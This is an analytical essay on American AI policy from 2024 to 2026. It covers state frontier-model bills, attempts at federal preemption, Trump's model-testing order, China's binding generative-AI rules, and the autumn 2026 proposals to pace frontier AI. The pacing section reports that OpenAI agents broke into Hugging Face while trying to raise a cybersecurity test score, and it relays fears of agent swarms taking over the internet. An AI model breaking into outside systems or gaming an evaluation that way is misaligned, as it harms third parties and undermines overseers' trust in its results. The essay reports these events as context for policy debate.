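| | Models covered | Developers covered | Limit on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Any except governments | None |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | None |
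| RAISE Act, New York (as passed in June 2025) | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Those that have spent over $100 million training such models | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Above $50 million in yearly revenue, with more duties above $500 million | None |

None of these bills exempts a developer for being Chinese. Their revenue thresholds would exempt some Chinese start-ups, but not a company as large as Alibaba.

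### The ten-year moratorium

While California was debating SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws through preemption, a federal rule that bars states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's tax and budget bill, which included a provision that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Laws that applied to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have survived. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced the rest "with essentially nothing".

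The moratorium did not distinguish between American and foreign companies, which makes it an odd way to compete with China. It would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws against DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, even when Chinese companies offered chatbots to American teenagers. American companies would probably have gained more, since they sell more in America and are easier to sue.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the moratorium a condition for receiving some federal broadband money, so that it could stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Republicans as well as Democrats opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children online and about her state's musicians, whom a Tennessee law protects against AI imitations of their voices.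 She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for state laws on both subjects, but the exemptions protected only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so, saying the provision could let technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. Cruz voted to strike it, after saying that China was among those who hated the moratorium. Like the 95–0 vote on the Byrd–Hagel resolution, the tally hid a real division, because once the compromise collapsed, supporters had no reason to go on record for a measure that was certain to lose. The vote shows that the moratorium lacked a majority, but not that 99 senators rejected the competitive-disadvantage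 argument.

### Why the argument did not carry the Senate

Most of the laws the senators were worried about had little to do with the AI race with China. A ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, or on copying a singer's voice, does not noticeably slow the training of a frontier model. The premise that limits slow the home side was therefore weak for most of the laws the moratorium would have suspended, even if it was stronger for a bill like SB 1047. Supporters could have limited the moratorium to laws on frontier models. Because it covered nearly all state AI laws, it invited people to weigh a general fear about China against risks to particular children, musicians and consumers at home.

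The governors' objection was about states' authority, not China's conduct. Many Republicans think states should govern themselves unless there is a strong reason to the contrary, and several Republican-led states had passed AI laws of their own. Evidence that China was completely unregulated would not have answered someone who thought Washington should not suspend Arkansas's laws. It also mattered that the moratorium put nothing in place of the state laws, because a senator who feared China and wanted a single national rule could still vote to strike it.

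The argument did better where fewer people had to agree. A committee chairman can put a provision into a thousand-page bill, and members will vote on the whole bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in the House bill and would have voted against it if she had. The moratorium lost in the Senate, where it faced a separate vote and members had to consider how they would defend it to their governors and constituents. Polls also suggested that preemption was unpopular.

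### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump supported him in a social media post, writing that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". There was no agreed text on what the standard would require or whom it would bind, so the only definite effect would have been on state laws. Like the moratorium, preempting those laws would have freed Chinese developers as well as American ones.

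An argument about a rival suited the defense bill, but it still failed to get preemption included. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida. Preemption also needed Democratic votes, because the defense bill, unlike a budget bill, can be filibustered in the Senate. In early December Scalise conceded that leaders would look for another place for it.

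Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it he described "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and said that American companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order placed no duties on American or Chinese developers.

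An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or the state gave way. About a week after the order, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in New York. Trump also instructed his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress but, with the Senate vote in mind, told them to leave state laws on child safety alone.

### A federal law in exchange

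The next serious attempt paired preemption with federal requirements for large developers. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. They could have been liable for up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

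The sponsors were gentler about China than Trump had been. Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted it to "set the global standard", but neither named a rival. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) does refer to competitors. It would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess how their AI standards and security practices differ from American ones, which bears directly on whether a rival will slow down. Members of Congress would then have an official account of the rules Chinese developers follow, which they could compare with what lobbyists told them.

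A Chinese developer above the thresholds would have the same duties as any other. American courts generally presume that a federal law applies only within the country, so the duties would probably attach to the company's American business and not to models it kept in China. But the federal government can block imports and freeze assets, so it could enforce such a law against a Chinese company far more easily than California could, which partly answers Lehane's complaint.

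Groups representing industry, civil society and labor still opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already run ads against it in Trahan's state. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock, who writes about AI risks for the Institute for Law & AI, thought courts might extend the preemption further, because no earlier preemption law had used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating".

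On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. Its stated purpose was to avoid a patchwork of state rules and, in Obernolte's words, to keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In fourteen months, the sponsors of preemption had gone from proposing to suspend nearly all state AI laws to proposing to replace a few of them with federal requirements, while their language about American leadership had hardly changed. This suggests that the objections of 2025 had been to the breadth of the preemption and the lack of federal regulation.

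OpenAI moved even further in September 2026, when Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. He listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. A year earlier he had warned Newsom that Chinese companies would ignore state laws, and the super PAC that Brockman helped launch had attacked the RAISE Act as a gift to China. Lehane now endorsed four more California bills and said that the company had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The essay doesn't mention China, so the change in position rested on a new weighing of the harms, not on any claim that Chinese companies had become more likely to obey state laws.

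Lehane also reversed the argument, much as Dale Bumpers had done over SALT II. He wrote that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it, so strong safeguards help America lead. This is reasonable, but it would be a weak reason to accept a limit that slowed American companies a great deal.

### The case for one national rule

The best case for a federal law rests on problems that state laws create within the United States, not on competition with China. A frontier model is much the same product in every state, so a developer will often follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California's legislature, which Ohioans did not elect, then decides what people in Ohio can use. Developers also have to duplicate work when many states have different rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a lighter compliance burden as one purpose of the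 federal plan. For frontier models this burden is probably smaller than companies have claimed, because the transparency requirements of California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, as Bullock notes.

Federal expertise is a better reason than foreign competition for Congress to override state AI laws. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information, which federal agencies have and states mostly don't. OpenAI made this point in 2024, and it would be just as true if no other country were developing AI.

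Bullock adds that federal agencies can write detailed regulations and keep them up to date. His example is the audits in the new Illinois law, which requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards but gives no state agency explicit power to define those requirements. AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete by being lenient. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal agency would license auditors, set minimum requirements and write rules on conflicts of interest. California's law has a similar gap. Elon Musk's xAI complies with it by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and generally, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

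There was also some evidence that the federal government itself needed a proper AI law. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Whether or not the decision was right, officials were improvising with powers that Congress had designed for other purposes.

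Only some of these arguments for federal rules also support removing state ones. Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the federal system, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the department did little or did its job badly, a state whose law had been preempted could not step in for three years. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, but that exchanging state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise".

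Plans in the House in November 2026 would make the federal rule a minimum and keep stronger state laws in force. This would preserve most of what a federal agency could add, including licensed auditors and access to classified information, and it would protect people in states with no AI law. But the rules would not be uniform, since a developer would still have to satisfy the strictest state. Companies that want a single rulebook can legitimately object to that. Their objection doesn't depend on competition with China, and a Chinese company selling in the same states would have to satisfy the same rules.

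## The 2026 order on testing new models, and China's own binding rules

In May 2026 President Trump used the competitive-disadvantage argument against a voluntary program. He was due to sign an executive order on May 21 under which AI developers could give the government early access to their most powerful models, so that officials could test how useful the models would be to hackers. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington.

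Trump delayed the order, telling reporters that "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). He did not mention any limits Chinese developers might face.

### The order that Trump cancelled

The White House had drafted the order because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave it only to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by calling an urgent meeting of financial executives. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser,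 suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. The draft order instead explicitly ruled out any mandatory license.

It's uncertain how much China had to do with the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). Some in the industry also asked why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws. According to another report, the reason for the cancellation was that several chief executives couldn't come. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, all spoke to Trump in the hours before he cancelled. Musk denied causing the cancellation, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

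Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which published the draft order, says Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary program might become mandatory. The first two points are hard to combine, because if companies were already letting the government test their models, an order inviting them to do so would not add much delay. The third is more serious, but it is an objection to a possible future rule rather than to the draft order.

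Trump's supporters were divided. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to require testing of advanced models.

### What changed in June

Trump signed the order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is almost word for word the draft he had refused to sign, except that the testing period is 30 days instead of 90.

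The testing program has three parts. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and decides which are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Officials and developers together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks, who get the model early so they can repair their systems.

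In the order, the 30 days come before developers release a model "to other trusted partners", though news reports usually described them as a wait before public release. A company that gave its model first to the government, then to partners and then to the public could take longer than 30 days to reach public release, but it would decide how long to leave between the last two steps.

Developers can't opt out of one part of the program, the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The agency can therefore classify a model as covered without being asked, but the order imposes no duties based on that classification.

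The sentence ruling out mandatory licensing was already in the May draft, so the signed version did nothing more to calm the fear that voluntary testing would become compulsory. Opponents got 60 days, and CSIS seems right to read this as a compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and those worried about the American edge over China. The dispute had therefore become one about quantity, and Sacks soon gave a number that makes the calculation possible.

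### How much of the lead could testing cost?

On June 8, Sacks argued on television against "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models before release, not against the order Trump had just signed. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said. "So really, every month counts." Fox Business reported the remark in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

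If every day of testing were a day lost to China, the fraction of the lead lost would be the testing period divided by the lead. The table counts a month as 30 days. Its first row uses a lead of three months, the low end of Sacks's June 2025 estimate, reported by PolitiFact, that Chinese models were three to six months behind.

| American lead | Share lost to 30 days of testing | Share lost to 90 days |
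|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33 percent | 100 percent |
| 6 months | 17 percent | 50 percent |
| 9 months | 11 percent | 33 percent |

On Sacks's figures for 2026, the signed June order would reduce the lead by 11 to 17 percent, and the cancelled May order by 33 to 50 percent. Someone who accepted these numbers would have had a real reason to prefer the June order.

But they are upper bounds on how far the government's testing period could set developers back, and probably far above the true figure. The program is voluntary, and the 30 days are a maximum. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, so the program would add delay only if its testing took longer than those tests already did.

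More importantly, testing delays the release of a finished model but not research, because the company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and the government holds each one for 30 days. The delays don't accumulate, so after two years the sixth model is released 30 days late, not 180.

This would change if late releases also slowed research. A company needs income from one model to pay for the next, and it learns from how customers use its products. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the order, took concerns about the 90-day window seriously for similar reasons. They wrote that a lab that takes part ships later than one that doesn't, and acknowledged that someone could sincerely worry about the "compounding cost" of slowing American AI. They also noted that models might have to wait in a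 queue, because companies had recently released six within three months and the government's testers might not keep up. These concerns are reasonable for a 90-day window but much weaker for a 30-day one, and the first is about competition between American labs at least as much as about China.

The administration soon accepted a delay of comparable length, evidently because officials thought preventing some harms justified losing a few weeks. On June 12, ten days after the signing, it imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. He said the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Fortune,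 2026). Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. This limit was binding, and by the same crude arithmetic, the delay was 7 to 11 percent of Sacks's lead for that company.

Later releases followed the order's pattern more closely. OpenAI worked with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. The order had called for a testing framework by August 1. On August 4, officials reviewed a draft with the companies in Washington, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy also makes it harder to check the argument that testing creates a competitive disadvantage, because outsiders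 can't see how long testing takes or what it finds.

### What a Chinese company must do before release

China had binding AI rules of its own during this period. It began regulating AI seriously in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, and then restricted deepfakes. It has since issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The most important is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023.

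The Measures cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or help people organize, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If a company refuses to correct violations, regulators can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

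The numbers come from technical standards. The current one, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since November 1, 2025, and it kept most of the tests from a document of 2024. In outline, a company has to go through these steps:

1. It checks a random sample from every source of training data, such as a website. If more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source. It repeats the check after collecting the data.
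2. It filters all the training data. Assessors then inspect at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data must find 98 percent clean.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and updates them every month.
4. It tests the model's answers. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks, so in a sample of 1,000 answers no more than 100 may fail.
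5. It tests what the model refuses to answer, with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.
6. It submits the assessment when it registers, and waits for the regulators to approve the service.

The list of risks shows what the government cares about most. It begins with incitement to subvert state power and also covers separatism, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, copyright and privacy. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated the standards, notes that other countries recognize some of these risks, while others are specific to China's censored internet. None of the 31 risks mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons. The earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence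 Services* (2024), from National Technical Committee 260, did tell companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, or help people write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it didn't require the test questions to cover those dangers.

These requirements slowed some companies at first. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. A three-month wait would equal the longest testing period in the draft Trump rejected, though that testing would have been voluntary and the Chinese approval was mandatory.

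Since then the government has gone beyond political content. The 2023 Measures already required labels on generated images and video, and later rules broadened that requirement. Regulators have also turned to job losses and to the psychological harm that chatbots, including those people treat as friends or partners, can do to users. Labels and safeguards for companion chatbots change a finished product, so they probably have little effect on how fast a company can build a more capable model.

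| | American order of June 2026 | Chinese rules on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Providers of public services that could influence opinion |
| Main subject of the tests | Skill at cyberattacks | Forbidden or harmful content |
| Pass mark | None | 90 percent of sampled answers |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days | Several months for some companies at first |
| Penalty for staying out | None | Possible suspension of the service |

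### Catching up under regulation

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, published his article the day after Trump signed the order. He argues that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world. When the generative AI rules arrived in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. By early 2025, DeepSeek's success had wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. Sheehan concludes that regulation and competition are compatible, and adds that neither version of Trump's order was nearly as burdensome as China's rules.

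Sheehan gives most of the credit for China's progress to researchers, capital and computing power, but he thinks the way China regulated also helped. Officials wrote narrow rules quickly, left the details to technical standards, and learned from frequent meetings with companies. Companies also helped write the standards. The drafters of the current one include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which are unlikely to have agreed to tests they couldn't pass.

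His evidence is good against the claim that binding rules must make a country lose the race. It is much weaker on how much the rules held China back, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Companies that spent months waiting for approval might have earned money or improved their products sooner, and some of those that turned to industrial uses might have built strong models. China could have caught up a year earlier. It also started from behind, and following others is often easier than staying ahead, so its record may be weaker evidence of how testing would affect a leader.

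More recent events don't settle the matter either. Sheehan writes that American companies regained some of their advantage over the past year, and Sacks estimated their lead at three to six months in 2025 and six to nine months in 2026. China had binding rules in force both while it gained ground and while it lost some of it, so something other than the rules must explain at least one of those changes.

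The other limit is that the Chinese rules mostly restrict the content a model may give the public. The Measures don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore build a model that excels at breaking into computers and use it internally without passing the content tests. The rules do require checks on the training data of a public chatbot, so they cover part of its development, which is more than the American order does. In its preface to the 2025 standard, CSET found it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements were, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models. China is bound by its own law, but mainly on a different subject from the one Trump's order addressed.

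People who cite the Chinese rules often want to say both that China is slowed down too and that regulation doesn't slow anyone down much, but these points partly conflict. Either one weakens the argument against 30 days of voluntary testing, which assumes that testing would slow the United States and that China would slow down less. If testing before release is a serious burden, China has carried a heavier one than anything Trump considered. If it is a light burden, it probably wouldn't slow the United States much. Checking for cyber skills may take longer than checking for forbidden content, but the order limits the check to 30 days.

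The same reasoning would not apply to a limit on training itself. China's record does not show what happens to a country that stops building larger models, because its rules have never required companies to stop.

### The argument from the Chinese side

An opponent of regulation in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States, and in one way has better grounds, because a Chinese company's American rivals are close to unbound. They face the transparency laws of a few states and a voluntary federal program. China is also behind, by Sacks's estimate, and has less computing power to make up for lost time.

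A comprehensive AI law would be the natural target for this argument. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Legal scholars also wrote drafts. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes one from early 2025 as a "stalking horse", a text put forward to see how others react. Meanwhile the government kept issuing separate rules for separate problems, an approach officials call "small, fast, flexible".

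Fear of falling behind the United States may have contributed to the delay. The 2023 Measures put "equal emphasis on development and security" and encourage Chinese work on algorithms and chips, so officials were certainly weighing speed against control. Another good explanation is that narrow rules had given regulators most of the control over content that they wanted, and were much easier to revise than a comprehensive law. A government can put off such a law for those reasons without believing that regulation would make it fall behind.

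After Trump cancelled his order, American developers were left with the testing they had already agreed to, whereas Chinese developers still had to register their services and pass the tests after China put off its law. An American who cited the missing law as proof that China was unregulated would therefore be wrong.

A comprehensive Chinese law would matter most if it covered training as well as release, because the 2023 Measures largely leave training alone. American opponents of limits would then face a rival whose labs had to follow binding rules on developing AI.

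## The proposals of autumn 2026 to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies began asking for limits on their own companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down, and several of his competitors agreed. China, America's rival in AI, had binding rules on what a chatbot could tell the public, but none on how fast a lab could build a stronger model.

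Calls to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023, when an open letter asked for a pause. They gained momentum in July 2026, after agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

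Some OpenAI researchers also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government support for an international effort to develop the necessary tools. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. The jurisdiction could be the United States alone or, as in the petition, many countries. The group's plan put international coordination first, but the group thought it might be good in practice to start with domestic rules. People who wanted a slowdown were therefore already distinguishing an American one from a joint one.

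### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly building its own successors, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

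1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This would need some government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law.
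3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Only global coordination would include China. Because the steps could happen in any order, the United States might slow down before China agreed to anything. Amodei nevertheless wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

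That claim depends on something else slowing China. If the United States is nine months ahead and its labs slow down by a quarter, they lose three months a year to a rival at full speed, and the lead is gone in three years. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that, to compensate, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers. If those controls also slowed China by a quarter, the United States would keep its lead.

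Amodei shared his opponents' premise that relative position matters greatly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a marginal advantage in AI models turns into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant. Supporters of racing have to answer these questions too.

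*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Their support did not bind their companies. Amodei said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

### How officials replied

Trump replied within days, while visiting Ireland. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins," and told reporters that "we're leading China in AI" and "frankly I want to keep it that way". Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that he also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China.

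But Trump also dismissed the danger itself, calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots were not going to take over the world. He wrote that the only safeguard the nation needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". If the danger is imaginary, slowing down is pointless even when the rival slows down too, so a Chinese promise to do so would have answered only his objection about China.

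House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a pause would give up the American lead. He was talking about a pause by the United States, and did not say what he would think of one that included China. According to Hsiao, European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Both replies addressed a more drastic plan than Amodei's, since he had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

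Garekar quotes a September 13 post by David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI again by the end of the month. Sacks told companies with frightening unreleased models that he would support a decision to slow down, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

Sacks's willingness to let a leading American company slow down is compatible with his statement in June that every month counts against China. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI and Google can keep the American lead, whereas a coordinated slowdown would hold all of them back. On this view, the competitive-disadvantage argument is strong against a binding constraint on the whole industry but weak against one company's restraint. It still leaves open what to do if Chinese companies accept the same constraint.

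None of these replies distinguished a slowdown by the United States alone from one that China joined. The difference matters to someone who, like Trump, wants to stay ahead. If both countries develop AI at half speed, a nine-month lead becomes an eighteen-month lead, because the follower needs twice as long to cover the same distance. Trump could have accepted a joint slowdown without giving up the lead, provided that China kept to it, but Beijing might not have agreed to stay behind.

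Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, came closest to treating China as a possible partner, but he was discussing accidents and did not propose that either country slow down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On September 20, a few days before a state visit by Xi Jinping, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls. This made agreement easier, but it also removed what Amodei had treated as half of the bargain.

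Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. The Chinese account of the results of the visit, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily, 2026), has one item on AI. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

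Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on November 10. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian news agency Sputnik, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also wanted to show how two great powers can combine competition with responsible leadership.

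A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold for alerts, a government can avoid giving a warning by deciding that an incident was not serious.

The channel does not limit what either country may build, so it did not change China's status as a rival. It could still matter later, because a government that learns of accidents in the other country gets some idea of how that country judges the danger, and because a conditional constraint would have to cover, among other things, the assessment of models before deployment. Amodei applauded the hotline in his second essay.

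### The White House Accord

Four days after Xi left, Trump brought AI executives to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

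Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the Vice President used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

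In May, Trump had refused to sign an order on voluntary testing because it might hinder the American lead. By September he was asking the same industry for audits and outside evaluators, though his view of the race had not changed and China was no more bound than before. No Chinese company signed the Accord. The effect on American speed probably looked small, since the companies could police themselves and the reported terms did not require them to develop models more slowly. Public alarm had also grown after a series of security failures, which made doing nothing harder.

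On December 3 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. That is workable if the first month is spent on preparation, but an audit done before the standards are set could only check a company against its own rules.

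### A six-week delay

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30. It outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. These constraints would be binding, and none of the five headings makes them depend on what China does, although Amodei again wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

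In the same essay, Amodei used the competitive-disadvantage argument, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He and Trump therefore agreed that an American halt would be a mistake because of China. But Amodei thought a country in the lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety, while Trump did not accept that the safety problem was real.

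Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

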